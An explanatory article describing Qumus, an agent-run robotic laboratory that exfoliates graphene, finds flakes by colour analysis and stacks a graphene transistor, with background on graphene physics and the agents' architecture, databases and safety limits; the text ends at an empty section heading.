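# Qumus: an AI-run robotic laboratory that made graphene and assembled a graphene transistor

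## Why are graphene devices still made by hand?

Qumus is a small robotic laboratory, run by AI programs, that makes graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and assembles devices from it. A team led by Princeton University, with members at the University of Michigan, California State University, Northridge, and Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, announced it in a preprint of 18 May 2026. In response to requests in plain English, Qumus peeled graphene from graphite, searched for settings that give larger pieces, recovered from two failures, and stacked graphene and a second crystal on metal contacts to form a transistor structure. People supplied only raw materials and electricity for the graphene request, according to the trade report *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (The Quantum Insider, 2026).

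The AI programs are agents, which are language models that work toward a goal in steps. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a text, which lets it answer questions and write code. An agent calls a tool, reads the result and uses it to choose the next call. An office agent might use a web search and a calendar. The tools in Qumus are robot arms, heaters, a microscope and a database of past experiments. Physicists have been making graphene devices by hand for two decades.

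### Graphene and the tape method

Graphite, the material in pencil leads, is a stack of graphene sheets. Within each sheet, carbon atoms bond tightly in a honeycomb pattern, 0.142 nanometres apart (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Only the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between surfaces in close contact, holds the sheets together, so a modest pull separates them. Many other crystals are layered in the same way, and their separated sheets, like graphene, are called two-dimensional materials.

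Physicists long presumed that a single flat sheet of carbon would be unstable and curl up into soot or tubes. In 2004, Novoselov, Geim and colleagues reported making one in *Electric Field Effect in Atomically Thin Carbon Films*. The Manchester-led group repeatedly peeled small blocks of graphite to get films up to 10 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), some a single layer thick. They studied more than 60 electrical devices made from films less than 10 nanometres thick.

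In exfoliation, a person usually peels thin layers off a crystal with ordinary adhesive tape, then presses the tape onto a chip and pulls it away, leaving thin pieces called flakes. According to the review *Production, properties and potential of graphene* (2010), a piece of graphite one micrometre thick needs about a dozen rounds of sticking and peeling. Such a piece holds roughly 3,000 layers, each about 0.34 nanometres thick. If each round halves the thickness, twelve rounds divide it by 4,096, which is enough to reach a single layer.

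Real crystals seldom split down the middle, though. In *Automated Tabletop Exfoliation and Identification of Monolayer Graphene Flakes*, Courtney, Pendharkar and colleagues (2025) model each peel as dividing a flake of thickness t into two flakes of thickness αt and (1 − α)t, where α is at most one half. After n peels, a crystal of N layers becomes 2ⁿ flakes. A flake that came from the thinner side k times has thickness Nαᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the share of such flakes is the binomial coefficient "n choose k" divided by 2ⁿ. With 3,000 layers, eight peels and α = 0.3, the 256 flakes range from about 173 layers down to a fraction of one layer, which represents a single layer covering only part of the original area. The most common thickness is about six layers. More peeling would make the thick flakes thinner but would also reduce the area of the thin ones, so large single layers stay scarce.

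Manufacturers can grow graphene over large areas from hot gas, but moving the grown film onto silicon has typically involved solvents and sometimes etching chemicals. Courtney and colleagues report that tape remains the leading method where physicists want samples with as little disorder as possible. Twisted stacks grown from gas also had small single-crystal regions, still only about 10 micrometres in size according to *The 2D Materials Roadmap* (2025).

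### How one layer of atoms becomes visible

A person can find graphene with an ordinary microscope, even though it lets about 97.7% of visible light through, because it sits on a silicon chip coated with a thin film of silicon dioxide. Some light reflects from the top of the oxide and some from the silicon beneath it, and the two reflections strengthen or weaken each other depending on the colour of the light and the thickness of the film. The same effect produces the colours of oil on a puddle. A graphene flake on the oxide slightly lengthens the light's path and absorbs a little of the light, which changes how the reflections combine and makes the flake look a faintly different shade from the chip around it.

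Blake, Hill and colleagues (2007), in *Making graphene visible*, worked out how faint a graphene flake looks on the chip. They defined the contrast as C = (I₀ − I)/I₀, where I₀ is the light that the bare chip reflects and I is the light that it reflects with graphene on it, and they measured values of up to about 12%. Both effects of the flake matter, because when they set its absorption to zero in the calculation, the predicted curve no longer resembled the measurements. The oxide works best at thicknesses of about 90 and 280 nanometres. At 200 nanometres, in white light, the group could find only flakes of more than ten layers. An oxide film of 315 nanometres instead of the standard 300 can also lower the contrast significantly.

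The contrast also rises in clear steps for one, two and three layers, so the image used to locate a flake can also show its thickness, which is useful to a person and essential to a machine. Finding the flake still takes patience because each peeling leaves millions of thicker pieces, according to Blake and colleagues. Electron microscopes and atomic-force microscopes, which trace a surface with a fine tip, were far too slow to search through them.

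### From tape to transistor

In a field-effect transistor, current flows between two metal contacts through a channel. The voltage on a gate, an electrode that doesn't touch the channel, controls how much current flows. In a graphene transistor, the channel is graphene. The simplest gate is the chip's own silicon, which a layer of oxide insulates from the graphene. It is called a back gate because it lies underneath. Ordinary metal films make poor channels because the gate's electric field dies out less than a nanometre below their surface. Graphene is only one atom thick, so the field reaches all of it.

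Graphene also has no protection from its surroundings. Novoselov and colleagues found that water vapour and ammonia changed the electric charge in their films. Device builders therefore often cover graphene with hexagonal boron nitride (hBN), an electrically insulating layered crystal of boron and nitrogen, or enclose it between two pieces of hBN. The hBN also keeps the graphene from short-circuiting to a nearby gate. Thin crystals piled up this way, held together only by weak attraction between their surfaces, are called a van der Waals stack.

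*High-yield fabrication of bubble-free magic-angle twisted bilayer graphene devices* (Díez-Mérida, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the manual work in detail. The device in that paper is harder to make than a plain transistor because it contains two graphene sheets at an angle of 1.1 degrees to each other, but most of the operations are the same.

The experimenter first loads the tape by sticking graphite to it and peeling repeatedly until thin crystals cover a wide area. Eight rounds can spread a crystal of 9 square millimetres over 25 square centimetres. Many people then press this "mother tape" against a fresh "daughter tape" and use the daughter tape. Natural graphite varies from crystal to crystal, and each loading comes out differently. Courtney and colleagues designed their tabletop peeling machine to load its own tape, but found this inefficient and went back to loading by hand.

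Next the experimenter presses the tape onto a chip and heats it, typically to about 100 °C for two minutes. The Stanford group think that the heat softens the glue, which then flows around the crystals and grips them better. The temperature is too low to loosen the layers of graphite from one another. Heating also leaves more glue on the chip, and no solvent-free method reliably removes a heavy deposit without harming the flakes. For hBN, which covers the tape sparsely and leaves much of the glue bare, Díez-Mérida and colleagues do not heat the chip before peeling.

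The researcher then peels the tape away at roughly a millimetre per second, at an angle that differs from person to person. Nobody has fully established which of these habits matter. When Courtney and colleagues controlled the settings by machine on 33 wafers, peeling speed explained only about 6% of the variation in the yield of good flakes. Conditions they did not control, such as tape loading, humidity and dirt, mattered about as much as the ones they did. Much of the skill has never been written down, which helps explain why a beginner can need months to match an experienced colleague's output.

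The experimenter now looks under the microscope for a graphene flake, which should be not only one layer thick but also large, free of glue and steps, and well away from thick neighbours that would get in the way of the stamp later. On the Stanford wafers, about a third of the single-layer flakes larger than 200 square micrometres (356 of 1,030) stood free of other material. A machine had peeled those wafers, so the share for hand-peeled chips may differ. Díez-Mérida and colleagues want the hBN to be 10 to 20 nanometres thick, since thicker pieces are stiff and pieces under 5 nanometres may tear.

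The experimenter lifts the flakes by dry transfer, using a sticky polymer stamp that carries them without liquid. The stamp is a soft cushion about two millimetres square, covered with a polycarbonate film and mounted on a glass slide. The experimenter lowers it by hand onto a chip at 100 to 120 °C until coloured rings show that it has touched, then lets the contact area spread slowly across the flake. The stamp picks up the hBN first, and the graphene then sticks to the hBN. The movement has to be slow because if the film jumps forward, it can tear the flakes, shift them, or trap bubbles between them.

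Before picking up each additional flake, the experimenter turns and shifts the chip until the flake lines up with the stack above it. Even a perfect alignment may not last, because the crystals slide over each other with very little friction and can move or rotate while the stamp presses on them. The Barcelona and Munich group folds the edges of the graphene over a sharp edge of the hBN, which locks the layers in place.

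To set the stack down, the experimenter touches the stamp to the new chip and raises the temperature to about 180 °C, so that the polycarbonate melts and stays behind with the stack. Pulling away too far while the film is still cool can break the stack, and any sideways movement tears it. The process stays dry until the end, when chloroform and other solvents wash off the polymer. The experimenter then adds metal contacts by drawing their pattern with an electron beam, etching the stack to shape with a plasma, and depositing chromium and gold as vapour. Alternatively, the stack can be placed on contacts that people prepared beforehand, which is the order the Princeton team chose for Qumus.

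### Time, failures and unused crystals

Courtney and colleagues asked members of their own laboratory how long this work takes by hand. They reported one to six minutes of peeling per square centimetre. For the 25 square centimetres that the group's machine covers in one run, that would be 25 to 150 minutes of peeling, plus 30 to 120 minutes of searching. These rough figures, from one group's memory, suggest that obtaining a single flake takes an afternoon at most, and that searching takes about as long as peeling.

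Stacking fails more often. Between 2020 and 2023, three experienced doctoral students in the group of Díez-Mérida and colleagues attempted about 56 stacks with their improved procedure. They finished 34, and 13 of those had at least one region within 0.1 degrees of the intended angle. That is fewer than one success in four attempts, although the paper's headline yield of 38% is calculated from finished devices only. A plain transistor doesn't require a specific angle, so the relevant failures to compare with Qumus are the 22 or so stacks that never became devices, though these also had more layers than Qumus's.

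The labour grows quickly with taller stacks. Masubuchi and colleagues, who built an earlier stacking robot, estimated that 29 layers would take a person more than 120 hours of continuous work, according to *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials* (2026), a review of robotic methods. The review also reports that researchers tend to consider the manual process too complex, risky or slow for repeating other groups' most important results. That seems a more serious problem than the hours, because findings remain uncertain if nobody repeats them.

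The Qumus paper also argues that thousands of layered crystals are known, but research stays with a few familiar ones because each new crystal needs its own round of skilled trial and error by hand. The first claim is well supported. *Novel two-dimensional materials from high-throughput computational exfoliation of experimentally known compounds* (2016) reports a computer search through 108,423 known compounds, of which 5,619 appeared to be layered. *Novel materials in the Materials Cloud 2D database* (Campi, Mounet and colleagues, 2022) reports a wider search, which calculated how strongly the layers hold together and found 3,077 different sheets that should come off their parent crystals, 2,004 of them easily. By then, experimenters had made somewhat more than a hundred two-dimensional materials.

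The second half is plausible but harder to establish. Experimenters cannot tell from a calculated binding energy whether anyone can grow a large, clean crystal of the compound, and some sheets decay in air, so they must be handled in a sealed box of inert gas. Working faster would not remove either obstacle. Still, funders evidently find the diagnosis persuasive. The US National Science Foundation is paying for a four-year, $20 million project to build remotely operated, AI-assisted laboratories. The University of Arkansas' *Robots and AI Could Speed Search for Quantum Materials* (2026) describes the university's share, $3.4 million to extend a facility that already automates the making of two-dimensional materials. Khoa Luu, who leads the project's AI team, expects procedures that took months to take hours or minutes, a much larger saving than the manual timings above could account for.

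## How does Qumus turn a request into laboratory work?

Qumus uses the same adhesive tape and polymer stamps that people use. *Qumus* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one compact workstation. Its left side peels crystals onto chips, and its right side searches the chips for flakes and stacks the flakes.

### The machine

The team built the peeling unit on the arm of a 3D printer. Two motorised wheels feed tape through it like the reels of a cassette, so the unit can unroll fresh tape, position it, peel it off and wind up the used part. Two robot arms beside the central work area carry chips, crystals and stamps between it and three storage tables. The stages, small platforms where the work happens, heat a chip to a chosen temperature and hold it down by suction. A microscope with a motorised focus takes images that Qumus searches for flakes. For stacking, one set of motors moves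 and turns the chip while another moves the stamp, which can align flakes to within a micrometre. Two cameras look down on the whole bench.

People prepare the crystals before a run. They put graphite or hBN on a strip of tape 19 millimetres wide, fix the strip to a glass slide, and attach a tiny QR code that encodes the material's name. An orange square on the opposite side makes the slide easier for the robot arm to pick up.

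The agents operate each instrument only through its controller, an ordinary program that turns a command such as "heat the stage to 100 °C" into signals for the equipment. The team wrapped these controllers in tools that an agent can call. A language model may respond differently to the same request, but a controller carries out the same command in the same way every time. The model's variability can therefore affect which commands the agents send, but not how the equipment carries them out.

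### The lead agent and its sub-agents

All the agents run in a loop that engineers call ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, because the model writes out some reasoning before each tool call. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of such a loop as

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

Here hₜ is the history so far, which begins with the task. The language model supplies π, which turns the history into an action aₜ. The environment E, here the laboratory, returns an observation oₜ, and f adds the action and the observation to the history. The model stays the same throughout, so the agent changes from step to step only because its history grows.

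The lead agent, which is also called Qumus, receives the user's request through a browser page. It checks whether the request is specific enough to act on, then drafts a plan of three to ten steps, which appears on the page so that the user can follow along. For each step, it sends a task to a sub-agent. If the reply contradicts one of the plan's assumptions, the lead agent changes the plan. Shi and colleagues modelled this arrangement on a university research group, with the lead agent as the professor.

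When a user asks for a graphene flake, the lead agent first calls the Project Manager, a sub-agent that looks up existing knowledge. The Project Manager can search the scientific literature online, records of earlier experiments (including failed ones) and stored recipes. A recipe is a set of process settings, such as temperature and peeling speed, for one material and purpose. The Project Manager can also query another agent, the Physics Expert, about materials and physical constraints. The Project Manager then returns a suggested recipe, and is instructed to keep the settings within the laboratory's operating range.

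The Lab Manager checks what is in stock and whether the equipment is ready. It can read the inventory, the status of the instruments and the results from the overhead cameras, but it cannot move anything. If there is already a graphene flake in stock, or a peeled chip that has not yet been searched, Qumus does not need to peel a new one.

If the store holds neither, the lead agent gives the job to the Processing Agent, the only sub-agent that operates the machinery. The Processing Agent looks for a suitable workflow, which is a stored sequence of machine actions, and runs it, or composes a new one if none exists. It then returns the settings it used and the outcome.

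When the user requests a device rather than a single flake, the Device Expert sub-agent calls programs that choose flakes from the stock and work out where each should lie. It has no access to the hardware either, and works entirely on saved images.

These sub-agents differ mainly in the tools they can call and in their prompts, the standing instructions that come before every task. The team could therefore replace the language model that runs the whole system without changing the prompts, and did so with six different models.

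### Why the sub-agents do not talk to one another

The lead agent assigns each task to a sub-agent using a template that sets out the job, the data or physical result required, the constraints and the expected reply. The sub-agent sends back a short report in a fixed format. Sub-agents do not exchange messages freely, and anything else that several agents need goes into shared databases. Shi and colleagues chose this arrangement so that people could trace each delegation and see which agent was responsible for it, for example when a chip turns out to be empty.

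Central control may also stop some mistakes from spreading. Kim and colleagues compared 260 combinations of agent teams, language models and tasks, with tasks from six collections that included web research, financial analysis and software repair. Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and pooled their answers, compared with 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator. They attribute the difference to the coordinator being able to check the work before combining it. This is good evidence for having a checker, but weaker evidence for stopping agents from talking to each other directly, since the agents that worked separately did not talk to each other either.

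A hub can also spread errors quickly. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of a mistake through a team of agents as an infection. In one version of the model, the fitted rate of spread was 0.67 for teams with a central hub and 0.37 for decentralised teams. The error eventually reached every agent in the teams with a hub and 98% of agents in the decentralised teams. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a reason to worry about hubs in particular. The specialised agents generally cannot see the whole task, so if the coordinator divides the work badly, they all work from the bad division.

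The two results are compatible if a hub helps when it checks the messages it receives and does harm when it only forwards them. Qumus has an advantage in checking over a text-only team. If a sub-agent reports that a chip is on the stage, the lead agent can have the Lab Manager check the camera image.

It is less clear that Qumus needs a team of agents. In a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, Kim and colleagues found that every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. Teams also struggled with tasks that involved many tools, because the agents shared a fixed computing budget and each had too little left to manage the tools well. Making a flake involves many tools and a strict order of steps. But Qumus had no fixed computing budget, and the machine's movements took most of the time, so the extra messages between agents probably did little harm. Shi and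 colleagues compared six language models within the same team, but they did not compare the team with one agent that had all the tools, so the benefit of dividing the work remains an assumption.

### From one arm movement to a whole exfoliation

The Processing Agent's workflows come in three sizes, which the team named after the way atoms build up into larger things.

| Level | Contents | Examples | Who writes it |
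|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | One simple operation of an instrument | Pick up a chip, set a heater, switch the suction on | People |
| Molecule | Several atoms that complete one job | Prepare the tape, exfoliate a chip, clear the stage | The Processing Agent may compose new ones |
| Assembly | Molecules and atoms that complete a long procedure | Exfoliation, flake search, stacking | The Processing Agent may compose new ones |

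Exfoliation shows how the levels fit together. One atom makes the left robot arm pick up a bare silicon chip at given coordinates. Other atoms put the chip down, switch on the suction, warm the stage and handle the tape. Atoms like these, joined in roughly the order a person would follow, make up the molecule that exfoliates one chip. The exfoliation assembly combines this molecule with one that spreads crystal over the tape and one that clears the stage. An agent can call the assembly by name and needs to fill in only four settings: the temperature, the waiting time, the peeling speed and the number of "massages", in which the machine works the tape against the chip.

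The tape-spreading molecule automates the loading that the Stanford group went back to doing by hand. Shi and colleagues do not compare tape prepared by Qumus with tape loaded by a person, so it is not yet clear which design does this better.

People wrote all the atoms, and the agents use them unchanged. This restriction is sensible because a faulty instruction to a motor could drive an arm into the microscope, whereas a badly composed sequence wastes a chip. At the two higher levels, the Processing Agent may combine existing pieces in a new order, which Shi and colleagues consider important for the system's growth.

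The paper gives no example of a workflow composed by an agent, however. The exfoliation, search and stacking procedures used in the demonstrations all appear in its list of skills as named functions, with no indication of whether a person or an agent wrote them. The list also discourages the Processing Agent from replacing higher-level workflows with its own series of atoms unless the user explicitly asks. So in ordinary use, the agent seems mostly to pick a ready-made procedure and set its parameters.

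### The three databases

Qumus keeps its records in three databases built with SQLite, a common program that stores tables of data in a file. The Materials Database is a stock list covering raw crystals, chips, flakes, stamps, electrodes and finished devices, along with microscope images.

Shi and colleagues describe the other two databases differently in two places. When they introduce the agents, they say the Project Database contains the goals and summaries of whole projects, and the Experiment Database contains the details of each process. When they describe the databases themselves, they say the Project Database contains instrument status, workflow templates, settings and a log of each step, while the Experiment Database includes the user's sessions, the agents' written reasoning, their tool calls and the replies. The second description is probably closer to the working system, because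 it is more detailed and because the browser page labels the databases "materials", "processes" and "experiments".

Links between the tables let a person trace a result back to its origins. A physicist who wants to know how Qumus made a particularly good flake can start with the flake's entry, which links to its position, its microscope image and the chip it lies on. The physicist can then find the workflow run that handled the chip, the template it used and the log of its steps. The agents' records show which agent called the workflow, what reasoning it wrote beforehand and what the tool returned.

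Few people who peel graphene by hand record this much, and a beginner with such a record could see exactly which settings an experienced colleague had used. But Qumus may not record everything that matters. Shi and colleagues don't list humidity among the recorded data, and it was one of the uncontrolled conditions that mattered on the Stanford wafers. A recipe stored on a dry day could look better than it is, and neither the agent nor a person reading the database could tell.

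### How the overhead cameras find objects

To pick up a chip, a robot arm needs the chip's position and angle. Qumus gets these from the two overhead cameras, which each supply 30 images a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A version of YOLOv8, an image-recognition program, draws an outline around every chip, stamp, piece of tape and QR code, a process called segmentation.

The team started with models already trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on images of its own bench. It used 261 images for the peeling side and 100 for the stacking side. Those totals include augmented images (altered copies of existing photographs), so the team took fewer photographs than that. The sets are tiny for image recognition, but the task is narrow because the cameras always face the same bench and the same few kinds of object. The photographs included realistic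 reflections and robot arms that blocked part of the view.

In use, the program discards any detection with a confidence score below 0.5. It reduces each remaining outline to five numbers: the coordinates of the object's centre (x, y), the lengths of its edges (w, h) and the direction of its short edge (θ). The angle θ only needs to range from −90 to +90 degrees, because an edge turned by 180 degrees lies along the same line.

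The program also has to determine which end of a glass slide is which, so it matches each slide's QR code with its orange square and calculates the slide's orientation from the pair. The QR code also identifies the crystal, so Qumus doesn't have to tell graphite from hBN by appearance. These markers make the system more reliable on its own bench, but another laboratory would have to label its materials the same way to use the method.

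Software then combines the two camera views into one map in the robot arms' coordinates. The Lab Manager uses the map to update the stock list, and the Processing Agent takes pick-up positions from it. Each update replaces the previous file in a single step, so an agent cannot read a half-written map. A separate program identifies flakes in the microscope images using fixed rules about edges and colours.

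Shi and colleagues do not report how often the overhead system misses an object or gets its position wrong. It worked well enough for the completed experiments, but those runs don't show how it would perform in other situations, such as when one chip is partly hidden under another.

### Limits on what the agents can do

Some of the safety limits are instructions in the prompts, which tell each agent to keep to its role, reject unsupported assumptions and hand over its results in the required format. A language model can fail to follow such instructions. In an experiment with hBN, for example, the Processing Agent labelled the material as graphene.

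Other limits are built into the tools, so agents cannot override them. The database tools let agents read records but not change them, so an agent cannot delete the record of a failure. Hardware tools run only predefined workflows and accept only settings within fixed operating limits, so a request for too high a temperature should fail before it reaches the heater. These limits do not catch a setting that is allowed but wrong for the job, such as the label "graphene" in the hBN experiment.

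The restriction to predefined workflows is compatible with the Processing Agent's freedom to compose new ones if people define the parts and the agent chooses only their order. The operating limits would then apply to each part separately, and Shi and colleagues do not explain whether anything checks the whole sequence. Two movements that are each safe can still be a bad idea in the wrong order, such as lowering the stamp before the stage has received a chip.

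Users can watch the agents' reasoning and the camera images live, cap the number of steps, and stop a run from the browser page. Each run uses a separate process from the web server, so a long experiment should not freeze the page and its stop control. Shi and colleagues do not describe what happens to a moving arm or a hot stage after someone stops a run.

These precautions look reasonable for a small bench where the most likely accident is a broken chip. The Quantum Insider points out that larger or more dangerous laboratories would bring further risks. With toxic gases or high voltages, for example, relying on a prompt for anything important would be unwise, and operating limits would have to cover combinations of actions as well as single ones.

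### What people, fixed code and the language model each do

Before the first request, people designed the machine, wrote the atom workflows and the prompts, collected the training images, prepared the crystals and made the metal contacts for the transistor. During a run they need only supply materials and power. Users can correct a device layout by hand on the browser page, but Shi and colleagues report no human intervention in the transistor run.

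Fixed code handles nearly all the work that requires manual precision or visual judgment. It moves the arms, focuses the microscope, recognises flakes, calculates the best position for each layer and monitors the stamp's contact with the chip. These tasks include much of what a new student spends months learning, so a large share of Qumus's ability comes from conventional engineering.

The language model interprets the request, chooses the order of the steps and the sub-agent for each, proposes settings, considers whether the result meets the request and plans a response to failure. Most earlier machines left these decisions to people or to rules written in advance. The decisions take up only a small part of the running time, but if the model didn't make them, someone would have to stay near the machine to restart it whenever something went wrong.

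### Is Qumus "self-evolving"?

Shi and colleagues describe Qumus as "intrinsically self-evolving", citing its ability to plan from earlier experiments and its growing store of workflows and recipes. They credit the term to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Xinzhe Juan and Mengdi Wang co-wrote both papers, so it seems fair to judge Qumus by the survey's definition.

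Gao and colleagues describe a system of agents as Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}). Γ is the way the agents are organised, ψ stands for their language models, C for their context (prompts and memory) and W for their tools. After the system attempts a task, with a record of actions τ and feedback r, a self-evolving strategy f produces a changed system:

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r).

In Qumus, Γ stays as people designed it. The language models do not change either, since Shi and colleagues report no retraining on experimental results. They trained the overhead vision system beforehand on photographs they had collected. The context C grows because the databases gain records that the Project Manager can retrieve. The tools W could also grow if the Processing Agent composed and stored new workflows.

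For Gao and colleagues, a change in memory alone can be enough if it comes from the agent's own experience, lasts and alters later behaviour. They also require that the system be able to explore or learn on its own initiative. Qumus's records come from its own experiments, and it can vary settings without being told which ones, but only to fulfil a user's request.

It is harder to establish whether the records change what Qumus does later. A stored recipe has no effect until the Project Manager retrieves it and the lead agent adopts it. The fullest account of Qumus using its own results comes from its search for a larger graphene flake. The team had cleared all earlier history before that search, so the results Qumus used came from previous attempts at the same request. Shi and colleagues do not report a later request where Qumus reached the goal sooner because of what it had stored.

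Gao and colleagues also distinguish degrees of self-evolution. Proto-evolution includes prompting a model with feedback from earlier attempts, while in strong self-evolution a system diagnoses its own weaknesses and reorganises itself without human involvement. Qumus is near the proto end, so "self-evolving" is defensible as a technical label, but readers who don't know the survey will probably imagine something much closer to the strong end.

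*An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies* (2026) describes a stacking robot that goes further than Qumus in learning from its results. It applies reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to data from each stack it makes. Qumus gives its records to a language model as notes but does not retrain the model on them. This has practical advantages, since people can read the notes and the team can keep using them when it switches to a newer model. Graphene-Info's *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and graphene FET* suggests that machine-learning models could also use Qumus's records to improve later devices, but the team has not reported doing this.

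Shi and colleagues expect Qumus's performance to improve over time, but they did not measure whether it does. Gao and colleagues recommend tracking an agent's success rate as it gains experience. They cite WebRL, a system that trains web-browsing agents on new tasks generated from earlier failures, where the success rate rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. Shi and colleagues ran Qumus five times with each of six language models on the same request for a graphene flake. They averaged the results to compare the models, and did not report whether later runs went better than earlier ones.

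More memory does not guarantee better results. Gao and colleagues report that agents can get worse when they have to take in too many past experiences at once. New knowledge can also interfere with old skills, and one way to detect this is a quantity called backward transfer:

BWTₜ = (1/(t − 1)) Σ (Jᵢ,ₜ − Jᵢ,ᵢ), summed over the earlier tasks i = 1 to t − 1.

Jᵢ,ₜ is the performance on task i after the system has completed t tasks. Suppose 40% of chips yield a usable graphene flake after Qumus has worked on graphene, and 50% do when it returns to graphene after working on hBN. The backward transfer is then +0.1, which means the hBN work helped. If the share had instead fallen to 30%, perhaps because the Project Manager now retrieved hBN recipes by mistake, the backward transfer would be −0.1.

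The request for a larger flake would make a good first test. The team could repeat it many times with the earlier records in place and many times with them cleared, then compare how many attempts Qumus needed. The repeats are necessary because the yield of a single chip depends so much on luck. The one search in the paper took more than four hours. If every search took that long, ten under each condition would take over 80 hours of machine time but hardly any human work.

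## How does it make and recognise a graphene flake, and does the language model matter?

The simplest request that Shi and colleagues gave Qumus was "Can you give me a graphene flake?" It didn't specify a size, and the user gave no further instructions. They used this request to show the system making graphene from start to finish and to compare six language models, using each in turn for all the agents.

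### From the request to the report

After getting a suggested recipe from the Project Manager, the lead agent posts its plan on the browser page and has the Lab Manager check the stock. If the database lists a graphene flake, the lead agent can report it. If it lists only an unsearched peeled chip, the machine still has to search the chip under the microscope. The machine peels graphite only when neither is in stock, which was the case in the demonstration, according to The Quantum Insider.

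After the peeling, a robot arm moves the chip to the microscope. Software finds the chip's bottom-left corner and measures every position on the chip from there. Qumus searches for candidate flakes at 10x magnification, then examines them at 100x to verify their thickness. It stores each flake's image and position so it can go straight to the flake later.

If the agents find no graphene on a chip, they can peel and search again until they have a piece to record. The lead agent then writes a report giving the workflow, settings, result and an evaluation. Shi and colleagues do not state how many chips a typical run used. This number would be useful because a run counts as a success whether the flake turned up on the first chip or the third.

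OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's web page about the paper, gives the total time for one flake as 39:32, presumably minutes and seconds. The page is a weak source, and it wrongly attributes flake recognition to YOLOv8, the program that monitors the bench, when a separate program recognises the flakes. But the time is plausible, because five rounds of peeling and searching for a larger flake took a little over four hours, or roughly 50 minutes each.

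Shi and colleagues divide the time into reasoning, observation and execution. Execution takes up most of it because motors have to move, the stage has to reach its temperature, and the microscope has to refocus as it scans. A faster language model would shorten only reasoning and observation.

The Stanford group estimates that peeling and searching each square centimetre by hand takes its own members between two and eleven minutes. Shi and colleagues do not give the size of their chips, but if the chips are a centimetre or two across, a practised person could probably match or beat Qumus's forty minutes. The machine saves human attention more than it saves time, since it can run while the physicist is asleep or doing something else.

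### How software finds a flake in a microscope image

To find a graphene flake, a physicist looks through a microscope for a patch slightly different in shade from the chip around it. Qumus does the same in four steps, using fixed rules.

The program begins by changing how it represents colour. A camera records each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, but equal changes in those numbers do not look equally large to a person. The program converts them to CIE-LAB, a colour scale in which L is the lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours is then

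ΔE = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²],

which roughly matches how different they look.

Next it looks for edges in L, a and b separately, using two operations. Dilation replaces each pixel's value with the highest value in a small window around it, and erosion replaces it with the lowest. The difference between the two results is large only where the colour changes inside the window, so it marks the outlines of objects.

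Window size matters a lot for graphene. Suppose the lightness falls from 60 to 57 across a flake's slightly blurred edge, by 0.5 per pixel. A window three pixels wide never contains a difference of more than 1, which camera noise could hide, while a window seven pixels wide contains the full difference of 3. But wide windows produce thick outlines and pick up specks of dirt. Shi and colleagues therefore use several sizes, the larger for very thin graphene and hBN and the smaller for thicker flakes with sharper contrast. The program inverts the resulting edge maps, so that the areas between edges become separate regions, and then combines the maps.

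The third step corrects uneven lighting, a real danger when the signal is so faint. Blake and colleagues measured contrasts of at most about 12% for graphene on a well-chosen oxide, so a modest fall in brightness towards the corner of an image could pass for an extra layer. The program compares the large regions in the image with a preset colour for bare chip to find out which of them are background. It samples 2,000 random points there and interpolates between them, which gives an estimate of how a chip without any flakes would look under the same lamp. For each pixel it then calculates

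corrected colour = measured colour − estimated background + standard background.

Subtraction doesn't fully correct for dimmer light, which reduces the flake's contrast as well as shifting its colour. But lightness in LAB rises roughly with the cube root of the light's intensity, so 10% less light shrinks the difference in lightness between flake and chip by only about 3.5%. A crowded image is probably a bigger problem, since thick crystals may leave few patches of bare chip to sample.

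Finally, the program averages the corrected colour over each region, compares it with benchmark colours learned from labelled images, and assigns the label of the nearest benchmark. For graphite, the labels are monolayer (one layer), bilayer, trilayer, four or more layers, bulk and debris. For hBN, which device builders choose by thickness, the labels are 10-nanometre bands up to 40 nanometres and one band for everything thicker.

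In this example with invented values, the standard colour of the bare chip is (50, 20, 10) in L, a and b. A region in a dim part of the image has an average colour of (43.5, 20.5, 6), and the estimated background there is (47, 20, 9). The corrected colour is therefore (46.5, 20.5, 7). Its distance from a monolayer benchmark of (47, 21, 8) is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.2. The table gives the distances from all four invented benchmarks, with and without the correction.

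| Benchmark | Invented LAB colour | Distance without correction | Distance with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | (50, 20, 10) | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| One layer | (47, 21, 8) | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Two layers | (44, 22, 6) | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Three layers | (41, 23, 4) | 4.1 | 6.7 |

With the correction the program labels the region a monolayer. Without it, the poor lighting would have turned the same flake into a bilayer.

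Shi and colleagues report that the method often needs fewer than five labelled images for a new material. That is a large practical advantage because there are thousands of candidate crystals, and most have no big collection of labelled photographs. The stacking robot in *An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies* instead uses a trained program, in which a version of YOLO finds flakes roughly and a second model traces their outlines in detail. A trained program can use shape and texture as well as colour, but it generally needs more examples. It is also harder to find out why it made a mistake, whereas a physicist who doubts one of Qumus's labels can look at the distances.

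The benchmarks depend on the lamp, the camera and the thickness of the oxide, so a new batch of chips may need new labelled images. Averaging can also give the wrong layer count. If the edge detection misses the boundary between a one-layer part and a three-layer part of equal size, their average colour may be close to that of two layers.

The nearest-benchmark rule also labels every region, however odd its colour. Having a benchmark for debris helps, but a thin smear of glue may well be closer in colour to graphene than to the debris in the training images. Shi and colleagues do not mention a maximum distance beyond which the program leaves a region unlabelled. They show sample images with the labels drawn on them, but do not report how often the program mislabels or misses a flake.

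### How sure is the number of layers?

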